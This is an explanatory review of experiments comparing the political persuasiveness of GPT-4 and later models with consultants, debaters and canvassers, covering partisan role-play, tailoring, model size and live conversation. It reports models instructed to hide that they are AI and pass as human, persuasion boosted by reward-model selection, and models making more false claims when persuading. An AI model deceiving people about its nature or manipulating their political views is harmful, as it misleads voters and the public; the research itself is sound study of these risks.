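# How GPT-4 in a partisan role compared with human experts at political persuasion

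## How the 2023 experiment set GPT-4 against political consultants

In a late 2023 experiment with 4,955 American participants, left-leaning arguments by the language model GPT-4 were about as persuasive as those by professional political consultants, and its right-leaning arguments were more persuasive than the consultants'. Telling GPT-4 to argue as a Democrat or a Republican made its arguments barely more persuasive. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reported these results in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*.

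A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which, so it can write an essay or a campaign message on request. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of the strongest available to the public in 2023. These models write in seconds and cost almost nothing to use, so a campaign that found their messages as good as a consultant's would have an obvious reason to use them.

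The data are from late 2023, but the study did not appear in a journal until 2025. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) cited it as a 2023 preprint. *AI & Society* received the manuscript in September 2024, accepted it in June 2025 after peer review, published it online that July and included it in the January 2026 issue.

### Why the question was open

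Earlier work had compared language models with amateurs. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the forerunners of GPT-4, wrote short messages in favour of policies such as banning smoking in public places or banning assault weapons. In two of the experiments, ordinary people also wrote messages for comparison. For the smoking ban, Bai and colleagues recruited these writers on Prolific, where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They accepted only writers who already supported the ban, and promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message.

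Readers rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. On the smoking ban, the model's messages raised support by 3.6 points more than a neutral text did, and the lay writers' messages raised it by 3.4 points more. On assault weapons, the figures were 1.8 for the model and 2.4 for the lay writers. Neither difference between the model and the lay writers was statistically significant. Readers rated the author of the model's messages as more logical and less angry, and the human authors as more inclined to tell stories.

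So a model had matched motivated amateurs. That is a low standard for campaigns, which hire professionals to write their messages, and Bai and colleagues acknowledged that experts might do better than the models. All their messages also argued for the policy, so it remained unknown how a model would perform when it had to argue both sides of the same issue.

Covert influence campaigns had used fake partisans for years. During the 2016 presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that passed for American ones. Some posed as liberals and tried to talk liberals out of supporting Hillary Clinton. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds.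 One percent of the respondents accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the Russian accounts. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

That evidence concerns the campaign as a whole, among people most of whom saw little or none of it. It cannot isolate the effect of the partisan disguise. An argument in a liberal's voice might well persuade liberals better than the same argument in a neutral voice, and a survey of feeds would not reveal the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues set out to measure this effect. They studied what they call partisan role-play, in which a model argues with the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican without naming a party.

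### Why a partisan voice might persuade

Social psychologists have long found that people are more easily persuaded by someone who seems like them. Republicans might therefore be more receptive to a message that sounds as if a Republican wrote it, whatever it argues for.

The other reason has to do with moral values. Most people argue politics from their own values, but the sociologist Robb Willer told Stanford News (2015) that arguments work best when they appeal to the audience's values. Researchers call this moral reframing. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Voelkel and Feinberg, 2017) reports a test of it from August 2016, in which 397 Americans read a short message against Donald Trump. One version accused him of disloyalty to his country and mentioned the Vietnam draft. The other accused him of unfairness towards Muslims. Conservatives tend to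 value loyalty more than liberals do, and liberals tend to value fairness more. Conservatives who read the loyalty version rated their likelihood of voting for Trump at an average of 56 out of 100, compared with 75 for those who read the fairness version. When the messages targeted Clinton, liberals' support for her was lower after the fairness message (63) than after the loyalty message (76).

These gaps are large for political persuasion, but the first is based on only 85 conservatives, and neither experiment included a group that read nothing. The wider evidence is also less consistent. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, a November 2025 paper, describes an earlier series of reframing experiments as supporting some effect, with mixed findings across issues.

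A language model looked like a natural instrument for both mechanisms. Its training text includes a great deal of writing by Democrats and Republicans, and earlier research suggested that models pick up fairly fine-grained information about what such groups believe. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore hypothesised that matched role-play, where the model's assigned party is also the reader's, could make messages more persuasive. They compared it with mismatched role-play, where the two parties differ, and with messages from GPT-4 without any role. (The paper's own words are "aligned" and "misaligned", which here have nothing to do with AI alignment.)

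### The design, and one participant's way through it

The researchers chose three issues on which Americans divide sharply by party, and took a stance for and against each.

| Issue | "For" messages argued that | "Against" messages argued that |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates | they are a good response to global pandemics (left-leaning) | they are not a good response (right-leaning) |
| Elections | U.S. elections are rigged (right-leaning) | U.S. elections are not rigged (left-leaning) |
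| Deportations | they are a good solution to illegal immigration (right-leaning) | they are not a good solution (left-leaning) |

"For" covers one left-leaning stance and two right-leaning ones, and "against" covers two left-leaning stances and one right-leaning one, so an average over all the "for" messages does not measure how well right-leaning persuasion worked.

The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions. The control group read no message and went straight to the questions, providing a baseline for measuring any persuasive effect. In the other eight conditions, participants read messages from one of four kinds of author (consultants, GPT-4 without a role, GPT-4 as a Democrat or GPT-4 as a Republican) arguing either "for" or "against". Each participant kept the same kind of author and the same direction for all three issues. An even split would put about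 550 people in each condition.

Of the 4,955 participants, 3,707 came from Prolific and 1,248 from Lucid, a similar recruiting service. All were adults in the United States who spoke English as their first language and had finished high school. The researchers balanced the sample by sex and party, and ended with 2,501 Republicans and 2,454 Democrats.

A Republican participant, for example, gives her age, sex, ethnicity and party. She also answers two attention checks, meant to catch people who click without reading. One asks about her news habits but includes an instruction, partway through the text, to choose "on-line sources only" regardless of her real habits. After she passes, the survey software randomly assigns her to GPT-4 writing as a Republican in the "for" direction, which for her is matched role-play.

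The three issues appear in random order, and she gets vaccine mandates first. She reads one of three messages that GPT-4 wrote for this combination, a case for mandates in terms that ought to appeal to a Republican. Then she rates on scales from 0 to 100 whether mandates are a good response to pandemics, whether enforcing them is a bad idea, whether it has good consequences and whether she supports them. She also guesses the author's party. She repeats these steps with a message that elections are rigged and a message in favour of deportations, two stances that Republicans hold more often than Democrats. At the end she says who she thinks wrote the messages, choosing from a list that includes a student, a politician and an AI language model.

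(The supplement to *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* prints this questionnaire with four rating questions per issue. Elsewhere it lists a fifth, on how the participant would vote in a referendum. The paper itself counts four.)

The researchers did not ask participants what they thought beforehand, so it is unknown whether any one person changed their mind. The persuasive effect is the average agreement among people who read one kind of message minus the average agreement in a comparison group, in points on the 0 to 100 scale. This works because random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except what they read. Bai and colleagues asked for opinions both before and after the message, which gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people but makes them commit to an opinion just before someone tries to change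 it.

### What GPT-4 and the consultants had to write

GPT-4 role-played under a standing instruction to adopt the language and beliefs of a "partisan American Democrat" or a "partisan American Republican". It had to argue for the assigned stance even where that party would normally reject it, so GPT-4 as a Democrat also argued that American elections are rigged. It had to use arguments that such a partisan would find persuasive, but it could not include any cue that revealed the party or refer openly to liberals or conservatives. Earlier research had found that party cues alone persuade people, so without them any advantage had to come from the voice and the choice of arguments.

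GPT-4 without a role received a much shorter instruction. In both versions, the researchers told it not to reveal that it was an AI, to try to pass for human, and to write an argument of around 187 words for the given stance. Hackenburg and colleagues write that they barred party cues in all conditions, but only the role-play version of the instructions they print contains that ban.

Eight consultants from American political consulting firms wrote the human messages, and all of them worked or had worked in political messaging strategy. The researchers kept recruiting until they had three messages for each of the six stances, 18 in total. The consultants' average age was 36. The reported gender split, 43 percent men and 57 percent women, fits seven people better than eight. Most of those the researchers approached would write only if they could stay anonymous. All eight were Democrats, because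 the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. Half of the 18 messages therefore argued for positions that the writers' own party usually opposes, which complicates the comparison on right-leaning messages.

The printed prompt for the consultants differs slightly from the one for GPT-4 without a role, although the paper calls them identical. The researchers asked the consultants to try their best to write "a message of less than 200 words" that could persuade a reader, which is close to the wording Bai and colleagues had used. They asked GPT-4 for "an argument" with a target of 187 words, the average length of the human messages. These differences seem unlikely to have decided the contest, though a "message" and an "argument" may call for somewhat different texts.

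The paper's total number of messages is also wrong. It reports 81, based on three messages for each of three issues in each of nine conditions, but one of those conditions was a control group that read no messages. The other eight conditions had 72 messages, 18 by the consultants and 54 by GPT-4.

### How the researchers separated effects from luck

Two groups of several hundred people will almost never give the same average, even if they read the same thing. A test of statistical significance calculates the P-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the messages worked equally well. By convention, researchers treat a result as significant when the P-value is below 0.05. A gap that misses this threshold may still be real but too small to detect with that sample. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in advance that a typical comparison,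 with about 1,666 people who each answered on three issues, had an 86 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). Their statistical models also accounted for the fact that one person's three answers tend to resemble each other.

If researchers run twenty tests of things that make no difference, on average one will produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The paper has six stances to test for each question, so it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008 for its results on single issues.

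Pre-registration guards against choosing which comparison matters after seeing the data. Researchers publish a dated record of their questions and planned analyses before they look at the results. Bai and colleagues, for instance, registered their smoking experiment on 14 November 2022 with a target of 1,200 participants, and finished with 1,203.

Hackenburg and colleagues pre-registered three comparisons: matched against mismatched role-play, matched role-play against GPT-4 without a role, and matched role-play against the consultants. They did not pre-register the comparison of the consultants with GPT-4 without a role, or the estimates of each kind of message against the control group. The first omission is unfortunate because role-play added so little that a campaign would most likely use GPT-4 without a role. The comparison of that version with the consultants deserves somewhat less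 weight than the planned one, which used GPT-4 in a matched role.

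## What the experiment found and how far the result can be trusted

Giving GPT-4 the reader's own party as a role added almost nothing to its persuasiveness. Averaged over all six stances, this matched role-play persuaded people 0.02 points less than GPT-4 without a role did. It persuaded them 1.23 points more on "for" stances (P = 0.258) and 1.28 points less on "against" stances (P = 0.244). Hackenburg and colleagues print both of these differences as positive because they measure agreement with the "for" statement, which an "against" message is meant to lower. From here on, a positive number means that the kind of message named first persuaded more.

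The role seemed to help only when arguing that elections are rigged (2.55 points, P = 0.024), and that result does not meet the corrected significance threshold of 0.008. When arguing that elections are not rigged, the estimated effect was about as large but negative (−2.44, P = 0.086). The paper describes the two effects as similar in size without mentioning that they have opposite signs.

Matched role-play did somewhat better against mismatched role-play, though its average advantage was again small and not significant (1.71 points on "for" stances and 0.58 on "against" stances). On two right-leaning stances, the difference remained significant after the correction. Matched role-play was 4.26 points more persuasive in arguing that elections are rigged and 3.69 points more in arguing against vaccine mandates. On average, it was about 3 points more persuasive across the three right-leaning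 stances and just under 1 point less persuasive across the three left-leaning ones.

On the right-leaning stances, GPT-4 without a role trailed the matched voice by only about 1.2 points, so the mismatched voice must have done nearly 2 points worse than no role. The mismatched voice therefore seems to have reduced persuasion more than the matched voice increased it, which makes the gap between them weaker evidence for role-play than it first appears.

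### Why the partisan voice did so little

Hackenburg and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may represent American partisans' beliefs inaccurately. It may also have portrayed partisans as stereotypes, because developers train such models on human ratings, which can push them towards the most common view in a group. As evidence for the first explanation, they report that readers identified the assigned party only 46 percent of the time.

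Hackenburg and colleagues report in their supplement that 51.1 percent of readers' guesses about the author were "Democrat" when GPT-4 wrote as a Democrat, compared with 44.8 percent when it wrote without a role. "Republican" guesses made up 41.6 percent when it wrote as a Republican and 35.4 percent when it wrote without a role. The role therefore moved readers' guesses by about six percentage points.

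This may have less to do with GPT-4's knowledge than with its instructions, which banned party cues and often made it argue for the other party's position. Someone who reads a case for deportations will probably guess that a Republican wrote it, whatever voice it is written in. If readers don't notice that the author resembles them, the resemblance is unlikely to make them more receptive. The experiment is a fair test of a disguised partisan voice, but it provides little evidence about an open one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that real influence operations may use open party cues and get larger effects.

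Moral reframing, the other mechanism they had in mind, could work without the reader noticing, but later evidence on it is discouraging. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had models argue with 76,977 British adults in live conversations, following one of eight strategies. Models told to use moral reframing did significantly worse than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

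Partisanship does matter when people are told about it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, GPT-4.1 talked with 2,144 Americans and tried to correct an economic misconception each of them held. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, next to a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. The warning reduced the change in belief by 28 percent, leaving most of the effect in place, and those who saw it argued back more.

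### GPT-4 against the consultants

The results against the consultants divide along political lines. The table gives GPT-4's advantage over them in points, with P-values in brackets.

| Message argued that | GPT-4 in a matched role | GPT-4 without a role |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 6.69 (<0.001) | 4.14 (0.002) |
| Deportations are a good solution | 4.88 (<0.001) | 3.39 (0.02) |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 5.94 (<0.001) | 6.27 (<0.001) |
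| **Mean, right-leaning** | **5.84** | **4.60** |
| Elections are not rigged | −1.58 (0.118) | 0.86 (0.406) |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.13 (0.181) | −0.07 (0.948) |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.15 (0.487) | 1.49 (0.354) |
| **Mean, left-leaning** | **−0.52** | **0.76** |

All the right-leaning results remain significant after correction for multiple tests, except the one for deportations when GPT-4 was given no role. None of the left-leaning results is significant.

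The paper's headline averages for matched role-play hide this split. They are 4.24 points on "for" stances (P < 0.001) and 1.08 on "against" stances (P = 0.325; the paper prints −1.08). The "for" average combines two large right-leaning wins with a left-leaning near-tie, and the "against" average combines one large right-leaning win with two slight left-leaning losses. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 is better at arguing for things than against them. Hackenburg and colleagues do describe the political asymmetry in their text.

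The largest gap between GPT-4 and the consultants was among Democrats reading that elections are rigged. GPT-4 writing as a Democrat persuaded them 12.99 points more. It also led by 8.43 points on deportations and 7.44 on opposing vaccine mandates. On rigged elections, it persuaded Democrats 3.71 points more than GPT-4 without a role did, the best single result for role-play in the study.

A chart in the supplement shows that Democrats who read nothing averaged about 20 out of 100 on the questions about rigged elections, while those who read GPT-4 as a Democrat averaged 35. GPT-4's advantage over the consultants among Democrats was 12.99 points, so Democrats who read the consultants averaged roughly 22. The consultants, who were Democrats themselves, therefore hardly moved their fellow Democrats. Republicans made up half the sample and GPT-4's overall advantage was 6.69 points, so it had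 almost no advantage among Republicans.

### Were the consultants at their best?

The consultants were all Democrats, so their right-leaning messages argued against their own side. The results in the table could arise because people write badly for causes they reject and GPT-4 has no such difficulty, or because GPT-4 is better than any consultant at right-leaning arguments. Only a test that included Republican consultants could distinguish these explanations.

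Hackenburg and colleagues counted words to check whether the consultants had put less effort into the right-leaning messages. The consultants' right-leaning messages averaged 184 words and their left-leaning ones 188, while GPT-4's averaged between 171 and 174. But the consultants could fill their 200-word limit with weak arguments as easily as with strong ones, so the count is very weak evidence about effort and almost no evidence about quality. The researchers concede that the consultants may have been worse at arguing against their beliefs, and that conservative experts might have matched GPT-4.

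The task was also unusual for political consultants. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that professionals may be more used to writing slogans, speeches or debate rebuttals than messages of eight to twelve sentences. They often work in groups and may spend weeks or months on a text. GPT-4 had no chance to revise either, whereas a campaign could have it write many versions, test them and keep the best. The experiment therefore compares something close to first drafts, which is useful but differs considerably from a contest between a consulting firm and a campaign using GPT-4.

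### What a tie means here

The claim that GPT-4 matched the consultants on left-leaning messages is based on three differences that are not statistically significant. For the message that elections are not rigged, the 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the published P-value runs from about 3.6 points in the consultants' favour to 0.4 points in GPT-4's. For the message in favour of vaccine mandates, it runs from about 2 points in the consultants' favour to more than 4 points in GPT-4's.

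These ranges are wide for political persuasion. In the smoking experiment by Bai and colleagues, the entire effect of the model's messages was 3.6 points. To show that two kinds of message are equally persuasive, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference must be to count as negligible, then show that the whole range falls within that limit. Hackenburg and colleagues report no such test, so the left-leaning results show no clear difference but don't establish that the messages were equally persuasive.

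Another reason for caution is that Democrats, who made up half the sample, already leaned heavily towards the view that elections are not rigged, so a message arguing for that view had little room to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that high existing support can shrink persuasive effects. It can also shrink the difference in effect between a good writer and a mediocre one.

### The luck of eighteen messages

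The experiment had thousands of readers but only three messages from each kind of author for each stance. Any single message may be better or worse than its author's average. Even if GPT-4 without a role and the consultants were equally good on average, chance could give one of them three stronger messages, which would look like a difference in skill. Adding more readers would not help, because they would all read the same few messages.

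The size of this problem depends on how much messages vary. In their 2024 experiment on model size, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the standard deviation between messages at 3.42 points, after allowing for the model and the issue. With that figure, the noise in a comparison of three messages with three others is

3.42 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 2.8 points.

For the nine right-leaning messages on each side it is

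3.42 × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 1.6 points.

GPT-4's advantage of 3.39 points on deportations is not much larger than the expected noise of 2.8 points, so chance is a serious alternative explanation. The mean right-leaning advantage of 4.60 points is nearly three times the corresponding noise of 1.6. The choice of readers adds perhaps another point of noise, but 4.60 is still more than twice the combined noise of about 1.9. On these assumptions, chance alone is unlikely to explain the right-leaning advantage as a whole.

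This is only an illustration. The 3.42 comes from 24 models, some of them small and often incoherent, so GPT-4's own messages may vary less. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the noise in comparing nine messages with nine others would fall to about 0.9 points. But eight consultants wrote all 18 human messages, so one weak writer could lower the scores of several.

The published analysis does not seem to account for chance differences between messages. The paper describes statistical terms for variation within and between participants but mentions none for messages. The simulation used to plan the sample size also gave each participant a separate baseline but treated the messages as interchangeable. If the final models did the same, the P-values in the table apply to these particular messages and are too small for conclusions about GPT-4 and consultants in general. Hackenburg and colleagues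 have put the data, code and all the messages online, so anyone can rerun the comparison with a term for messages.

### Who readers thought had written the messages

Twenty-five percent of participants who read only the consultants' messages named an AI language model as the most likely author. The figure was 27.1 percent for those who read messages from GPT-4 without a role, 25.3 percent for GPT-4 as a Republican and 18.8 percent for GPT-4 as a Democrat. AI was the most common guess for both human and machine texts.

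Hackenburg and colleagues cite lower rates of suspicion from earlier studies, 5 percent in Bai and colleagues and about 15 percent in a mid-2023 experiment. They conclude that people had grown more suspicious of everything they read without getting better at telling AI writing from human writing. The 25 percent rate for human messages supports this conclusion. Suspicion is also a poor explanation for the gap between GPT-4 and the consultants, since readers suspected both nearly equally often.

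The low figure for GPT-4 as a Democrat suggests that a role can make a text seem more human without making it more persuasive. That could matter to a covert operation whose accounts must pass for real people.

### Later tests of tailoring

Partisan role-play is a crude form of tailoring because it adapts a message to only one fact about the reader. Other researchers have given models more information about readers.

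Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, fed participants' survey answers into GPT-4 during the study so that it could write a new message for each person. Messages tailored to a reader's real attributes moved opinion by 4.83 points on average, and untailored ones moved it by 6.20 (P = 0.226 for the difference). On sanctions against China, the untailored messages were clearly more persuasive, moving opinion by 11.94 points compared with 7.29 for the tailored ones. Messages that drew on nine attributes were no more persuasive than those that drew on one.

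The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating this result as proof that AI cannot make tailoring work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, noting that they had tested one model with one style of prompt. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* also provides evidence that tailoring can work. It reports that, in seven sub-studies on consumer marketing, political appeals and health messages, ChatGPT's messages were effective when it fitted them to psychological traits such as personality or moral values. Such traits may give a writer more to work with than age or party does.

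Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's view with either a generic or a tailored message. Most of its approaches had effects of between 2.5 and 4 points, and tailoring brought no clear gain. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they would have detected a difference of about 2 points, which makes this null result more informative than most.

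The researchers also compared the texts and found that the tailored messages differed from the generic ones in wording but made largely the same core arguments. That may be why tailoring did so little. The same could be true of GPT-4's partisan roles, though nobody has reported this comparison for the 2023 messages.

The best-known evidence for tailoring arguments to the individual has recently become weaker. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of a participant ending up closer to its side by 81.2 percent, compared with a human opponent who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage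 was 21.9 percent and not statistically significant.

The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4's results with personal information and without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. The corrected P-value is 0.07, and the estimated gain in the odds is 48.7 percent, with a range from −2.9 to +127.6 percent. Tailoring could therefore have a large benefit or none. The finding that GPT-4 with personal information beat human debaters still stands.

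The most precise estimate of the gain from tailoring comes from the British conversations of 2025, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, including giving the model each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. The average gain was 0.43 points (range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of their experiments gained more than 1 point. Most of the studies above could not have detected an effect that small.

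Tailoring a message to the wrong traits can make it less persuasive than not tailoring it at all. When Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write for attributes the reader did not have, its messages moved opinion by only 3.12 points, half as much as the untailored ones (P = 0.016). *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in appeals for donations. Tailored messages beat generic ones in one of two studies, but wrongly tailored messages did worse than generic ones in both. Mismatched role-play also did poorly on right-leaning messages in 2023, which fits this pattern. A campaign with unreliable data about its readers could do better by sending everyone the same message.

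## Later tests with larger models, live conversation and stronger human persuaders

The 2023 experiment used one model, one format and eight consultants working outside their usual conditions. Hackenburg and various co-authors have since compared models of very different sizes, replaced the single message with a live conversation, and recruited human persuaders with more preparation and much better incentives.

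### Do bigger models write more persuasive messages?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 24 models on 25,982 Americans in April and May 2024 for *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). The 22 open models ranged in size from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, were among the strongest models of the time. Their developers had not disclosed their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. They gave the open models the same post-training, on 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences in post-training would not look like effects of size.

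Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy stances, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring Medicaid recipients to work. That made 720 messages. Participants read one message or none, then rated their agreement with the stance.

A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.77 points. Each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points (range 0.65 to 1.87), which gives

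doubling the size: 1.26 × ln 2 ≈ 0.9 points

a tenfold increase: 1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points.

On this formula, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much persuasion as going from 100 billion to 1 trillion, although the second step adds a hundred times as many parameters. The gains among the largest models may be even smaller. The curve that best fitted the data levels off, and it implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. But it fitted only somewhat better than the alternatives, one of which implied a gain of perhaps 5 points, so a ceiling is plausible but not established.

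To find out why size helped, the researchers scored every message on whether it was legible, stayed on the assigned issue and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for these scores, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. Small models were unpersuasive largely because they often failed to write a coherent argument for the right position. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus already had perfect scores. This explanation is tentative because researchers can't assign coherence to models at random, and some other quality that comes with size might explain the effect.

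Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude-3-Opus. This makes GPT-4's performance in 2023 look less exceptional, because a campaign could probably have got messages about as good from a model that runs on a laptop.

None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages either. That comparison is weak, though, because it used only ten human messages, one per issue, and researchers had written them for an earlier study that had already found them persuasive. The main analysis did allow for chance differences between messages.

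### What a conversation adds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on 707 political issues in live conversations with people in Britain. This let the models answer objections, which a model that writes only one message cannot do. Participants rated their agreement with a stance, exchanged between two and ten rounds of text with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

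Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41 percent) more in conversation than with its message, and the larger GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52 percent) more. A conversation also contains far more than 200 words, so these figures combine the benefit of replying to someone with the benefit of saying more.

It is unclear how many people took part. The published abstract gives 76,977 participants, and in the preprint Hackenburg and colleagues describe the same number as participants who answered the outcome questions. Online reading notes on the *Science* article give 42,357. Participants could hold more than one conversation, so 76,977 may count some people more than once, in which case both figures could be right. The notes are a weak source, but it is safer to treat 76,977 as a count of responses that may come from considerably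 fewer people.

Larger models were again more persuasive, but only modestly, with a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Post-training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. On the fitted trend, a gain that large would take more than a hundredfold increase in computing power.

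The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a separate reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 GPT-4o. The headline claim that post-training raised persuasion by up to 51 percent apparently comes from this result. The same method added only 0.63 points for commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily.

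Instructions also made a difference. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. This difference is the 27 percent gain from prompting reported in the paper's abstract, and it is several times the gain from personalization.

Hackenburg and colleagues favour claim density as the explanation. Claim density, which they call information density, is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Across the eight prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all experimental conditions, claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

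Responses with more claims also contained more false ones. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods seem more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the extra persuasion. In one test, a large Llama model told to make up information was no more persuasive than when it was told to use facts (−0.73 points, P = 0.157).

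This evidence is limited because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone and structure. The conversations also had no human persuader, so the expectation that faster access to information would give AI an advantage over people remained untested until the next experiments.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

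*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the work. The researchers randomly matched British participants with a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about a non-political topic, without telling them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in the three experiments on attitudes they followed the facts-and-evidence instruction that had worked best in 2025.

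The human persuaders were far stronger than in 2023. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy stances they expected to argue best, had 21 days' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in the group would win £1,000, and everyone earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The researchers also held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the top tenth.

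| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Selection and training clearly help people persuade, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of random crowd workers. But the debaters were still much less persuasive than the AI. When the researchers estimated an effect for each crowd worker, tournament winner and debater, no one's was higher than the AI's average.

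The debaters might have done better if they had learned from the AI that beat them. In the coaching test, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around that AI. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written there.

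The coached debaters wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (range −0.5 to 2.5). They still trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried the reverse and held the AI back. In the first experiment, debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restricted AI had to wait about 92 seconds and average 51 words. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length each day:

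new target = (51 − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected and *M* is the model's average message length so far. For example, if a model had averaged 57 words halfway through, its new target would be (51 − 28.5) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. This is better evidence of a tie than the left-leaning results of 2023, which had wider ranges. But the test changed length and speed together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

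Much of this pattern is consistent with differences in the number of claims made. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the conversation. In the conversations with the unrestricted AI and the human persuaders, the number of claims statistically accounted for nearly all of the AI's advantage.

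The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. An extra 1.6 claims was a 54 percent increase for the debaters, so they must have gone from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average, or something besides the number of claims helped them.

The set-up may also have slowed the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the humans could not start typing until their partner had replied. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers would work much faster. The AI outperformed strangers who composed every message from scratch, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that its lead may not extend to face-to-face conversation or to people whom the audience already knows and trusts.

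### Donations, and what remained months later

People can agree with a statement without giving up any money, so the fourth experiment gave participants a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they would donate to Save the Children. Their conversation partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from Appco UK, whose canvassers had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

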